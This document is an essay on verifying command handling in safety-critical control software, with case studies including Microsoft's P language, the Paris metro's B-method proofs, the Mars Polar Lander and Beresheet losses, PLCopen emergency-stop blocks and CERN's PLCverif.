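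Even when the requirements are complete, somebody must still write the code, and the code can have gaps of its own. *P* (2013), by Desai, Gupta and colleagues, describes a Microsoft programming language that removes this step. The programmer writes a set of state machines that send each other events. A compiler turns them into C code, and a model checker searches the same machines for errors.

Each P machine keeps its incoming events in a queue. For each state, the programmer can specify that an event causes a transition to another state, runs an action without changing the state, or is deferred. A state can also call another state like a subroutine, and the calling state can then handle events that the called state does not. If an event reaches the front of the queue and no state handles or defers it, the program has an error. To ignore an event, the programmer has to write an action that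 does nothing.

To keep hardware from flooding the queue, P does not add an event that is already waiting there with the same data, and this can discard a stop command that the operator needs. Suppose the delivery robot defers all four commands during a lift. The operator sends stop, decides it was a false alarm, sends reset and drive, then sees that the sleeve is caught and sends stop again. The first stop is still in the queue, so P drops the second. When the lift ends, the robot carries out stop, reset and drive in that order and sets off, although the operator's last command was stop. Desai and colleagues' remedy is to attach a counter to the event so that no two are identical.

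The checker can find unhandled events only if something sends events, so the programmer writes "ghost machines" that represent the outside world during checking. The compiler leaves them out of the finished program. The paper's example is an elevator with a ghost user who may ask the door to open or close at any moment, and the checker explores each choice. With a ghost operator for the delivery robot, the checker would soon try a lift command followed by a stop command and report that sequence as a counterexample.

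The checker cannot try every order in which the machines might run. If k machines are ready to run at each of n points, there are kⁿ possible orders, and for P programs in general no algorithm can decide whether an error is reachable. The checker therefore begins with the natural order, in which each event is followed by the events it causes, and allows at most d departures from it, each of which makes the machine whose turn it is wait. Desai and colleagues tested this on three programs, including the passenger lift. The checker found the bugs in faulty versions with d no higher than 2, and it had explored all the states when d reached about 12. Finding no errors at a low d is good evidence that none are reachable, but does not prove it.

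Deferral gives programmers an easy way to silence the checker, since they could defer every event in every state. P's definition therefore includes a liveness property: no event may wait forever. A run breaks it if

◇(enq(e) ∧ □¬deq(e))

Here enq(e) means that event e joins a machine's queue, and deq(e) means that the machine removes it. The symbol ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "from then on", so the formula describes an event that enters a queue and never leaves. The formula applies only to runs where every machine gets its turn. Programmers can exempt low-priority events that a constant stream of urgent ones might hold up.

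The 2013 checker did not yet enforce this rule. The paper's overview describes the liveness check as part of the verifier, but the chapter on testing leaves it to future work. Later versions of P do check liveness, but the rule still would not help the customer with the caught sleeve, because it prohibits only indefinite delays and this one lasted six seconds.

Microsoft used P for the core of the USB software in Windows 8, including the driver for USB hubs. This driver receives uncoordinated events from the operating system, the hardware and other drivers, sometimes while the computer is shutting down, and it must not crash even if a device misbehaves. Desai and colleagues give these figures for its machines:

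| Machine | States in the program | Transitions | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 196 | 361 | 5.9 million | 2 h 30 min |
| Port, USB 3.0 | 295 | 752 | 1.5 million | 3 h 30 min |
| Port, USB 2.0 | 457 | 1,386 | 2.2 million | 5 h 30 min |
| Device | 1,919 | 4,238 | 1.2 million | 5 h 30 min |

The explored states are far more numerous because they include variable values, queue contents and the states of the ghost machines. The device machine is almost ten times the size of the hub machine, yet the checker explored only a fifth as many states for it. One likely reason is that the developers had restricted some of the ghost machines to guide the search. The search therefore covered only the external behaviour that the developers allowed, and real USB hardware may behave in other ways.

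The checker helped the team find and fix more than 300 bugs. Most were blank cells, meaning events that the developers had not expected in a particular state. The new driver also recognised newly connected devices 30% faster on average than the old one. Desai and colleagues reported far fewer synchronisation problems, but they could not yet compare crashes in everyday use because Windows 8 had been on sale for only about a month.

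By 2017 Microsoft and several universities were also using P for robotics and distributed systems. Its best-known user today is Amazon Web Services, whose engineers check the designs of cloud services, including S3 storage, by modeling them in P.

### Unknown commands in spacecraft and drones

In a spacecraft, a command usually passes through a dispatcher, which routes it to the part of the software that should receive it. F Prime, a spacecraft software framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity. According to NASA JPL's *Svc::CmdDispatcher Component*, each component registers the numbers of the commands it implements, and the dispatcher enters them in a table. When a command arrives, the dispatcher looks up its number and forwards the command to the component that registered it.

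NASA JPL's *command dispatch* describes how the dispatcher handles failures. The dispatcher rejects any command with an unknown number and logs an error. If its queue is full, it drops the command and logs the loss. It limits how often it logs these losses to keep the log readable, so an engineer who counts the entries may underestimate them. If a component never reports that it has finished a command, the command stays on the pending list until somebody clears the list.

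NASA's other widely used framework, the core Flight System, leaves more of this to each application. By convention, an application that receives a command code it does not recognise sends an error message and adds one to a counter of rejected commands, which controllers on the ground can read. In MAVLink, a communication protocol for drones, the drone answers a command with a result code. One code means that the drone does not support the command, and another means that the command is valid but the drone cannot carry it out at the moment. If no answer arrives, the ground station sends the command again.

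F Prime's dispatcher deals with unknown commands but not unhandled ones, because its table records which commands exist, not which states can handle them. The delivery robot's stop command would have a number, so the dispatcher would forward it to the component that controls the platform, which is where the blank cell is. If the component discarded the command without reporting back, the command would at least remain on the pending list. If it reported success regardless, the operator would believe that the platform had stopped. MAVLink's "not at the moment" code fits this situation well, but a programmer has to write the line that sends it, and a programmer who forgot about stop during a lift probably didn't write that line.

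### Letting the compiler find the blank

Compilers for some programming languages reject a program that leaves a command unhandled in some state, but C, in which many controllers are written, allows it. C's `switch` statement selects a piece of code according to a value. If no case matches and the programmer has given no default, the program continues past the `switch` and the command is ignored, as in a statechart.

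In Rust, the equivalent `match` statement must be exhaustive, meaning it covers every possible value. A programmer can match on the state and the command together, which reproduces the sixteen-cell table in code. If the cell for stop during a lift is missing, the compiler rejects the code with an error that names the combination. Ada, a language common in aviation and rail, has had a similar rule since the 1980s. An Ada `case` statement examines one value at a time, so the programmer nests a `case` on the command inside each branch of a `case` on the state, and the compiler checks each level.

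These checks take moments and need no ghost machines. They are also stricter than P's search, which reports a blank only if some sequence of events leads to it. The compiler requires an entry even for combinations that can never occur, so programmers are tempted to cover everything they have not listed with a wildcard, `_` in Rust and `others` in Ada. The compiler can then no longer detect a missing entry. If somebody later adds a fifth state, loading, it creates four new cells. The compiler would normally reject the program until a programmer filled all four, but with a wildcard the program compiles and the new state silently gets the wildcard's response to every command, even stop.

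A compiler also checks only the commands on the program's own list. The radio delivers a number that may not correspond to any of them, so the code that translates numbers into commands must define a response to unrecognized numbers. Even a complete `match` has no effect on a stop command still waiting in a queue.

### A full table with a wrong entry

A programmer in a hurry can satisfy Rust's compiler, the RSML tool and P by writing "lifting" in the blank cell. This completes the table, but the platform still does not stop. P's liveness rule forbids deferring the command forever but allows the program to ignore it, because an ignored event leaves the queue.

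Whether a machine can safely ignore an event depends on what it is doing. In Desai and colleagues' passenger lift, the program ignores the signal that something is blocking the door if the door is already stopping, which is reasonable. If the same line were in the state where the door is closing, the door could close on a passenger, and the search for unhandled events would not report the line as an error.

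The seemingly obvious entry for the delivery robot, "stopped", is dangerous if entering that state cuts power to the lifting motor and the platform has no brake, because the platform may then come down on the customer's arm. Whether the platform should hold its position, sink slowly or back off a few centimetres depends on the load, the brake and where the sleeve is caught, none of which are in the table.

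## A driverless metro and two lost landers, 1998 to 2019

The Darlington verifiers concluded that proving a program is far easier if its programmers plan for the proof from the start. Matra Transport International did this with the software for line 14 of the Paris metro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. The software controls when the trains move and stop and when the train and platform doors open. RATP, the public transport operator, wanted automatic trains because they can run closer together, and bigger trains or stations would have cost too much.

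Matra used the B method, devised by the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. A developer begins with an abstract machine, which is a short mathematical description of variables, the operations that change them, and an invariant, a condition that must always hold. The developer then writes a series of more detailed versions, called refinements, until one is simple enough for a program to translate into ordinary code. At each step a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be proved to show that every operation preserves the invariant and that the new version does nothing the previous one forbids.

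### A braking rule and its refinement

Trackside computers send each train on line 14 a target, a point it must not pass (Boulanger and Gallardo, *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, 2000). The braking rule below is far simpler than the real one, but its refinement works the same way.

Suppose the brakes reduce the train's speed by at least 1 metre per second every second. A train moving at v metres per second then needs at most v²/2 metres to stop. If the target is d metres away, the invariant is

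v²/2 ≤ d

As long as this holds, the train can still stop in time. Every 0.35 seconds, the cycle time of the real software, the program chooses between power and brake. Braking always preserves the invariant, because the stopping distance shrinks by at least as much as the distance to the target. Power is riskier. If the train gains at most 1 metre per second every second, then the distance it covers in one cycle, plus the distance it needs to stop afterwards, is at most

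R(v) = v²/2 + 0.7v + 0.1225

The abstract machine therefore allows power only if R(v) ≤ d. It does not specify how a program should calculate this, and it does not require the program ever to choose power.

The refinement works in whole numbers. The program stores the speed rounded up, as k, and the distance rounded down, as r. A table T contains R for every whole speed, also rounded up, so T(10) is 58. The program applies power if T(k) ≤ r and brakes otherwise. The developer must prove that whenever the program applies power, the abstract machine would have allowed it:

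R(v) ≤ R(k) ≤ T(k) ≤ r ≤ d

The first inequality holds because R increases with speed and k is at least v. The others hold because the table's values are rounded up, the program has just compared T(k) with r, and r is rounded down.

At 9.4 metres per second and 57.9 metres from the target, the program rounds the speed up to 10 and the distance down to 57, so it brakes. The abstract machine would have allowed power, since R(9.4) is only about 51. This is acceptable because a refinement may be more cautious than the version before it, but not less cautious. Suppose a programmer rounded the speed down by mistake. For a train moving at 9.9 metres per second, 50 metres from the target, the program would look up T(9), which is 47, and apply power, although R(9.9) is about 56. The developer would find the mistake before any code existed, because the first inequality could not be proved.

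As with Jackson's lift, the proof relies on an assumption about how the brakes perform. On a slippery rail, the train can pass its target even though the program is correct.

### What the proofs and the tests found

Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, gives figures for line 14 and for a later project, a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
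| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved with human guidance | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months for those proofs | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On line 14, the tool proved almost 92% of the obligations automatically, and people guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so. The person-months are estimated from a rate of 15 guided proofs a day and exclude the work of writing the specification and its refinements. Matra used B only for the safety-critical part of the software, about a third of the total.

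RATP had to decide whether to trust the prover. The Darlington team had dealt with the same problem by repeating every proof by hand. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) reports that outside experts instead reviewed the prover, and that a second prover, built for the purpose, checked most of the first prover's mathematical rules. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand, and a third, very small prover checked the second. Matra then skipped unit tests, which exercise one routine at a time, and tested only the functions of the complete equipment.

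Lecomte reports that nobody found a bug after the proofs, in testing or in service, and that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2009. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which sells services based on the B method. According to ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), the software still controls the line after its recent extension.

Boulanger and Gallardo describe RATP's validation, which ran in parallel with Matra's. RATP's engineers built separate models of the safety functions and ran more than 5,000 tests on line equipment connected to a simulator of its surroundings. They made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions. Matra corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final release.

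The two accounts are compatible if the anomalies were in versions that Matra had not finished proving, or if the code correctly followed a wrong specification. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many of the 110 anomalies were of each kind. Either way, "no bugs" describes the software after RATP's corrections, so the proofs alone do not explain its record in service.

RATP also found many errors in the data that describe the track. Matra had kept these data separate from the code so that the same program could run anywhere on the line. The proofs assumed that the data had certain properties, which somebody had to check. In the braking example, if someone entered the target 20 metres too far along the track, every inequality would still be true, but the train could run 20 metres too far.

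Specifications were a harder problem. Lecomte notes that two or three lines of railway jargon can take a full page to express in logic, and that only specialists can judge whether the two agree. An error in the specification of another metro's automatic pilot left it unable to stop a train at a platform. Developers responded by modelling the equipment as well as the software. For new platform doors on line 13, they first modelled the doors and their controller together and checked that the doors could never give access to the track from the train or the platform.

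### The engine shutdown on Mars Polar Lander

For a spacecraft that lands on its engines, shutting them down too early is as dangerous as shutting them down too late. NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. Its engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might tip it over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground, and the first leg to touch down was supposed to trigger the shutdown.

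JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, includes a flow chart of the shutdown routine. The routine read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. In simplified form, it did the following for each leg:

1. `last = current`
2. `current = read_sensor()`
3. `touched = false`
4. `if last and current: touched = true`
5. `if touched and healthy and enabled: stop_engines()`

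The lander's software did not contain line 3.

Line 4 requires two consecutive readings so that a single false one does not count. When the radar detects an altitude of 40 metres, `enabled` becomes true and another routine checks the sensor. If the sensor's last two readings were both "on", the routine sets `healthy` to false, because the lander is still in the air and the sensor must be broken.

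The lander's legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could switch a sensor on for a few hundredths of a second. The table tracks one such sensor.

| Moment | Last two readings | `touched` | `healthy` | `enabled` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | off, off | false | true | false |
| During the jolt | on, on | true | true | false |
| After the jolt | off, off | true | true | false |
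| At 40 metres | off, off | true | true | true |

At the next reading, all three conditions in line 5 hold, and the engines stop. The sensor passes its health check because it is working properly again. The false signal is about a minute old, but nothing has cleared `touched`. Line 3 would have cleared it at every reading, and the software for the next lander, planned for 2001, included that line. In *Error Checking*, published in Dr. Dobb's, a columnist turned the flow chart into a short program and needed a long session with pencil and paper to confirm the fault.

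According to the board's chairman, Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when it was 40 metres above the ground. Without engines it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

### Why nobody noticed

The requirements for the whole spacecraft called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. Sudden jumps in the processor's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, and an early start kept the load constant. The same requirement added that use of the readings "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height later changed to 40 meters. JPL found that the software requirements omitted this sentence but included the others around it. Neither document mentioned false signals from the legs.

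The people who checked the code did not know about those signals. A test on 16 June 1997 showed that unfolding a leg could trigger its sensor. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

On 4 June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs on the actual lander with the touchdown software running. The sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signal from them. Technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing and the software did not respond. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and the software detected a touchdown. But nobody repeated the unfolding, which was the only part of the test that could have produced the false signal.

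In another test, the software correctly ignored a sensor that was stuck on, which gave the engineers some confidence. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL specialists listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures. The builder, Lockheed Martin, described its design and tests to them, and they were satisfied.

Engineers found the fault by accident while testing the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and released the button. The software later shut off the engines anyway.

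### How certain the cause is

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence comes from its code and from tests on the ground. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. JPL unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The false signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In each test, one leg's signal lasted more than 20 milliseconds and would certainly have set `touched`, and one leg is enough to stop the engines.

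NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls a premature shutdown "almost certain" if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines. Nobody knows whether it did. Casani listed six other plausible causes, including a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid and a parachute that came down on the lander. The board still saw "little doubt" about the probable cause. The fault in the code is beyond dispute, but the claim that it destroyed this lander remains a strong inference.

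### Would a proof have caught it?

The written software requirement called for a landing signal based on "two consecutive reads indicating touchdown" from a good sensor. It did not say when those readings had to occur. Let on(i) mean that reading i was "on". A literal translation is

if the engines stop at reading n, then on(k − 1) and on(k) for some k ≤ n

The lander's code meets this condition. Two consecutive readings were "on", the sensor later passed its health check, and the engines stopped after the 40-metre mark. A proof would have succeeded, and the lander would still have crashed. A stricter translation is

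if the engines stop at reading n, then on(n − 1) and on(n)

The code violates this stricter version, and a model checker would have produced the sequence in the table as a counterexample. Verification would therefore have caught the fault only if an engineer had chosen to write this version. Having to choose might have prompted someone to ask how old a reading could be, but the written requirement gave no reason to prefer the stricter version.

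Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2001) report a more encouraging result in *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing*. They modelled the touchdown software's requirements, and their tools generated tests that identified a potential fault. But they did this after the board had published the cause, so it is weak evidence that a team in 1997 would have found it.

A proof against the spacecraft requirement would have had a much better chance of catching the error. If the software must not use readings from above 40 metres, changing those readings must not change what the engines do afterwards. The health check needs an exception, since it uses the two most recent readings at the 40-metre mark. Even with that exception, the lander's code fails this test, because a jolt at 1,500 metres determines whether the engines stop at 40. The missing sentence was a gap in the specification,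 and a proof that started from the incomplete document would probably have missed it.

JPL's investigators found another fault in the code that handled radio commands. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver if no command arrived for a set time, but after landing, the software started that countdown only once it received a valid command. If the main receiver failed during the descent, no command could arrive and the countdown would never begin. This is a liveness failure, in which the lander can keep waking, finding no command and going back to sleep forever. In some cases a separate program would have switched receivers a few days later, and JPL did not think the countdown fault had caused the loss.

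### The restart command on Beresheet

Beresheet, a privately funded Israeli lander, crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019. Six days later, SpaceIL, the non-profit organisation behind it, gave a preliminary explanation, which Spaceflight Now reported in *Errant command doomed Israeli moon lander, officials vow to try again*. SpaceIL said the trouble began at an altitude of 14 kilometres. Controllers sent a command to correct a problem with an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration. The command set off a chain reaction that switched off the main engine and prevented it from restarting.

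SpaceIL engineer Yoav Landsman confirmed to Davis that one of the units had shut down and that the command was a response (*Software Command to Fix Faulty Sensor Doomed Beresheet*, 2019). The lander had a second unit, so the failure alone would not have caused the crash.

SpaceIL and its partner, Israel Aerospace Industries, never published their full investigation. The most detailed account comes from the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education organisation, which described the findings about a year after the launch:

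1. Restarting one unit briefly blocked communication with the other, so for less than a second the computer received no acceleration data.
2. The computer was programmed to treat this as a navigation fault and reboot.
3. Engineers had sent software corrections during the flight, but the computer kept them only in its working memory, and the reboot erased them. It rebooted about five times before they loaded again.
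4. The reboots shut down the main engine. Restarting it required voltage from two sources, and only one worked after a reboot. The team had discovered this defect just before launch, too late to repair it.

In the last data from the lander, at 149 metres, it was falling at 134 metres per second and moving sideways at 947.

The computer had defined responses to both the command and missing data. When a reboot cancelled a manoeuvre earlier in the flight, the team could plan another. But during the landing the engine had to keep running to slow the descent, and it never restarted after the reboots. A proof that treated the two sensor units as independent would have shown that the lander could survive the loss of either one. A model could have revealed the fault only if it included the interruption that restarting one unit causes in the other.

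SpaceIL's statement and Landsman's confirmation establish the sensor failure, the command and the engine shutdown. The steps between the command and the shutdown are plausible and specific, but they come from the Davidson Institute's account of an unpublished investigation. That account does not explain why the sensor unit failed.

Nobody can know whether Beresheet would have landed if the controllers had not restarted the failed unit. In a recording from the control room, people object to the restart just after the command is sent. Opher Doron, who had run the space division at Israel Aerospace Industries, blamed a series of malfunctions rather than human error, but others on the project disagree. The team had planned several landing drills during the flight but cancelled them because of the workload.

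## Emergency-stop and operator-command code in industrial controllers, 2006 to 2026

Factories usually assemble their stop code from ready-made parts, so a mistake in one part can turn up in every machine that uses it. Engineers wrote the software of Mars Polar Lander and Beresheet, by contrast, for one spacecraft each. Factory stop code runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Many times a second, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program once and sets its outputs. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages for programming PLCs.

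In 2006 the automation association PLCopen specified a library of twenty safety function blocks, according to *Verification and Validation of Safety Applications based on PLCopen Safety Function Blocks* (Soliman and Frey, 2009). A function block is a piece of code with named inputs and outputs that can remember values from one cycle to the next. Under the current edition, PLCopen's *Safety Software Technical Specification Part 1* (2023), most engineers don't need to write safety code, because they can draw lines between blocks that are already certified. Those who do write their own must give every `CASE` statement an `ELSE` branch, so that every state has some response, and may not use loops that could run forever. Like a wildcard in Rust, the `ELSE` branch can also hide the fact that the programmer forgot a state.

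### Inside the emergency-stop block

The library's block for a red button is called `SF_EmergencyStop`. It has five inputs and one output that matters for safety.

| Signal | Meaning when true |
|---|---|
| `Activate` (input) | the block is in use |
| `S_EStopIn` (input) | nobody is pressing the emergency stop |
| `S_StartReset` (input) | no manual reset is needed when the controller starts up |
| `S_AutoReset` (input) | no manual reset is needed when the emergency-stop button comes out |
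| `Reset` (input) | the reset button is down |
| `S_EStopOut` (output) | the machine may run |

The button's logic is inverted, like its wiring, so `S_EStopIn` is false when someone presses the button or a wire breaks. Every signal in the table also starts false, so the machine does not run if an engineer forgets to connect `S_EStopIn`. The prefix `S_` marks a separate data type for safety signals, and a compiler that supports the type can reject a program that feeds an ordinary signal into a safety input.

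The block has nine states, and `S_EStopOut` is true in only one of them. With both automatic resets switched off, a normal day goes like this:

| State | `S_EStopOut` | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | false | `Activate` becomes true |
| Init | false | the block finds that it needs a manual reset |
| Wait for button 1 | false | the emergency-stop button is out |
| Wait for reset 1 | false | the reset button goes down |
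| Enabled | true | someone presses the emergency stop |
| Wait for button 2 | false | the emergency-stop button comes out |
| Wait for reset 2 | false | the reset button goes down, and the block returns to Enabled |

There are two pairs of waiting states because the rules for starting up and for recovering from a stop can differ. The remaining two states report errors. The block enters one of them if the reset button is held down while the emergency-stop button is still pressed, and leaves it only when the reset button is released. The block responds to `Reset` only when it changes from false to true, so a taped-down reset button cannot enable the machine. The two-state controller needed the same fix for its start button.

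PLCopen has had to revise how the reset button works. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, requires the reset to take effect when the button is released, not when it is pressed. German safety bodies judged both methods equally safe, but some assessors disagreed, and a few installations were not approved. PLCopen therefore added a separate block for the reset button. One of its settings requires a press and a release, with a minimum and a maximum time between them.

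If an engineer sets `S_AutoReset` to true, `S_EStopOut` becomes true as soon as the emergency-stop button is released. PLCopen allows this setting only where something else prevents the machine from restarting. A proof that releasing the button does not start the machine must therefore assume either that `S_AutoReset` is false or that the rest of the program prevents a restart.

The specification also contains an error that a check for contradictory outputs would catch. Two optional outputs give the operator instructions. `SafetyDemand` means that the emergency stop is still active, and `ResetRequest` means that the operator should press reset. PLCopen's general rules allow only one of them to be true at a time, because both together would confuse the operator. But in the state table for `SF_EmergencyStop`, both are true in "Wait for button 2" whenever the reset button is not pressed. A control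 panel built from the table would display a reset request while the emergency-stop button was still pressed in. The matching table for light curtains, whose block PLCopen calls functionally equivalent, has the correct value. The error cannot start a machine by itself, since these outputs only provide information, but it remained in a document that PLCopen has corrected several times.

### Merging two channels

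An emergency-stop button normally opens two circuits, but `SF_EmergencyStop` has only one input for it. Another PLCopen block, `SF_Equivalent`, merges the two signals first. Its output is true only if both signals are true, so either circuit can stop the machine. When the signals differ, it starts a timer and reports an error if they still differ when the timer expires.

If one of the button's two contacts has welded shut, pressing the button opens only the other circuit, which still stops the machine. If the program simply joined the two signals with "and", the machine would work normally after the reset, with only one good circuit left and no warning. `SF_Equivalent` keeps its output false and waits for the second signal to change too. Because the welded contact never opens, the time runs out and the block reports an error, so maintenance staff know to check the button.

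The comparison can detect a welded contact only when somebody presses the button, which may not happen for months in a well-run factory. It cannot detect the fault if both contacts are welded, because both signals stay true and therefore match.

### The same block as a model and as code

PLCopen describes its blocks with diagrams, tables and prose, which a person has to interpret before a tool can check the blocks. Soliman and Frey call these descriptions "semi-formal" in the journal version of their work (2011). They translated the blocks into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, for the model checker Uppaal.

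*Formale Verifikation von Sicherheits-Funktionsbausteinen der PLCopen auf Modell- und Code-Ebene* (Biallas, Frey and colleagues, 2010) covers the verification of PLCopen's safety function blocks both as models and as code. Checking both makes sense because a program can go wrong in ways that a model of it does not show.

For example, a program can skip a state if it makes two transitions in the same cycle. The following lines show how this can happen:

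`if state == wait_button and estop_in: state = wait_reset`

`if state == wait_reset and reset_rises: state = enabled`

Suppose an operator releases the emergency-stop button and presses reset, and the controller reads both changes in the same cycle. The first line changes the state to `wait_reset`. The second line then checks for that state and changes it again, enabling the machine before the cycle ends. With a `CASE` statement, the program runs only the branch for the state in which the cycle began, so it stops at `wait_reset`. The reset button is still down in the next cycle, but the program responds only to a new press, so the operator has to press it again.

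Both versions follow the diagram, and neither is clearly dangerous here, but a proof about one does not apply to a controller that runs the other. PLCopen does not specify which to use and notes that exact timing depends on "IF versus CASE".

A misplaced bracket can even make two states active at once, if a program stores each state in its own yes-or-no variable. Suppose `waiting` should become true when the emergency-stop button comes out and false when the operator presses reset:

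`waiting = (waiting or released) and not reset_rises`

Now move the bracket:

`waiting = waiting or (released and not reset_rises)`

Once `waiting` is true, nothing can make it false. After the reset, the program is both waiting and enabled. A tester who only watches the motor may see nothing wrong, because the machine almost always starts and stops when it should.

A timed automaton is always in exactly one state, so it cannot contain the bracket error. The skipped state is also hard to find in a model, because whoever draws the automaton decides, perhaps without realising it, how many transitions fit into a cycle. Checking the code therefore complements checking the model, which can show whether the design is sound but not how the programmer implemented it.

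### Formulas that every program satisfies

A model checker answers only the question in the formula, so the formulas deserve as much attention as the program. A verifier can easily write one whose conclusion repeats part of its own condition. Its form is

if A and B, then B

The formula "if A and B, then B" is true whatever A and B mean. For example, if A is "the emergency-stop button is in" and B is "the output is off", the formula becomes "if the button is in and the output is off, then the output is off". Even a program that ignores the button satisfies this, because when the output is on, the condition is false, and logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The useful property would be "if the button is in, then the output is off", where B appears only in the conclusion.

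Such a property is called vacuous. It holds for a reason unrelated to the program's quality, so verifying it is no evidence that the block is safe.

Even a sensible formula can be vacuously true if its condition never occurs. Suppose a verifier wants to show that a reset enables the machine only when the emergency-stop button is out, but forgets to let `Activate` become true in the model. The block stays in Idle and never reacts to a reset, so the proof succeeds without testing any response to one. To guard against this, the verifier can ask the tool to prove that the machine is never enabled. If the tool finds no counterexample, something is wrong with the model. The verifier can also delete the line of code that stops the machine and run the original proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on that line.

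In a theorem prover, a program can be written as a set of statements about its inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that the requirement follows from them. If the statements contradict each other, any requirement follows from them. In *Formal verification of function blocks applied to IEC 61131-3*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2015) therefore proved two theorems for each program. The first states that the program meets its requirement. The second states that the program has at least one possible output for every permitted input, which rules out a contradiction.

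### Errors in the standard's own examples

Pang and colleagues, including Lawford and Wassyng from the Darlington redesign, applied that project's function tables and its prover, PVS, to the blocks in the 2003 edition of IEC 61131-3. Many of these blocks were in a non-binding annex of examples, but according to Pang and colleagues, manufacturers based their libraries on it. These are general-purpose blocks rather than PLCopen's safety blocks, but control programs of all kinds need timers, counters and limits.

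| Block | Purpose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `HYSTERESIS` | switch on above a limit and off below it, with a deadband around the limit | with a negative deadband, the output can flip in every cycle |
| `CTUD` | count up and down between two limits | if the limits are swapped, the counter can freeze |
| `DELAY` | repeat each reading N cycles later | there is no delay if the block is on from the start |
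| `AVERAGE` | average the last N readings | the block divides by zero if N is 0 |
| `STACK_INT` | put numbers on a stack and take them off again | one version stores a new number only when the stack is already full |

Like the error found with PVS in Darlington's general trip routine, the deadband error comes from an unwritten assumption, in this case that the deadband is not negative. With a reading of 1, a limit of 2 and a deadband of −2, the program switches the output on when it is off, because the reading exceeds 2 + (−2) = 0. It then switches the output off, because the reading is below 2 − (−2) = 4. The output keeps alternating for as long as the reading stays at 1.

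The `DELAY` block stores readings in a ring of 128 places, with a write pointer and a read pointer that should always be N places apart. But both pointers start at zero, and the block separates them only in a cycle when its `RUN` input is false. If `RUN` is true from the beginning, the pointers move around the ring together, and the block outputs every reading immediately. An attempted proof by induction failed at the base case because the claim was false when the block started. The proof succeeded after Pang and colleagues started the write pointer at N.

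The standard gave `STACK_INT` both in text and as a diagram. Pang and colleagues used PVS to try to prove that the diagram always behaved as the text described. The proof failed, and the formula PVS could not prove led them to a missing "not" in the diagram.

Other blocks were ambiguous. The standard defined the `PULSE` timer only by a timing diagram. When the input comes on, the output should stay on for a fixed period. The diagram does not show what happens if the input comes on again exactly when that period ends. The timer might start a second pulse immediately or miss the signal. Anyone writing a function table must choose between these behaviors, because one row must cover that moment.

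Some of these findings are stronger than others. The standard described most blocks in one line at most, so Pang and colleagues had to write the requirements themselves, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree with those requirements. Someone could even want an output that flips in every cycle. The findings on `DELAY` and `STACK_INT` are harder to dispute, because `DELAY` contradicts the standard's own one-line description and the two versions of `STACK_INT` contradict each other. Pang and colleagues checked the printed examples, not manufacturers' products, so their work does not show how many controllers inherited the errors. The 2013 edition of the standard no longer contained the annex.

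### Doors and keys at CERN

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, develops a free tool called PLCverif that makes model checking easier for PLC engineers. It translates a PLC program and its requirements into the input of an existing model checker, runs the check and presents any counterexample as a table of variable values. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* describes how Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used PLCverif in 2021 on the system that protects people at the Super Proton Synchrotron, one of CERN's large accelerators. The system must stop the beam if somebody opens a door, and keep the doors locked while the beam is on.

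The accelerator has 16 access zones, each with its own PLC. All 16 PLCs run the same program, with settings that list the doors and emergency handles in each zone. Line 14 of the Paris metro also used one program with separate settings for each place, but Matra's proofs assumed that the track data were right. CERN wanted its requirements to hold for every possible combination of settings. The design document gives these requirements as 106 formulas for 29 program modules.

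One module decides whether each safety chain, a group of doors and beam-stopping devices, is safe. Its inputs and settings total 1,846 yes-or-no values, which allow about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations. PLCverif checked all 16 chains in 41 seconds and found no violation in any combination. This is fast because the underlying tools do not try the combinations one by one. CBMC, for example, turns the program and the negated requirement into one large logical formula and searches for values that make it true. If no such values exist, no combination can violate the requirement.

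Another module controls the change between beam mode and access mode. Here PLCverif found several discrepancies, and Fernández and colleagues describe two:

- In a check of the conditions for switching to beam mode, it produced a counterexample after 93 seconds. The program was right, but the formula in the design document lacked a variable.
- In a check of the conditions for releasing an access key, it produced a counterexample after 147 seconds. This time the program lacked some of the conditions, and the engineers added them before the system went into service.

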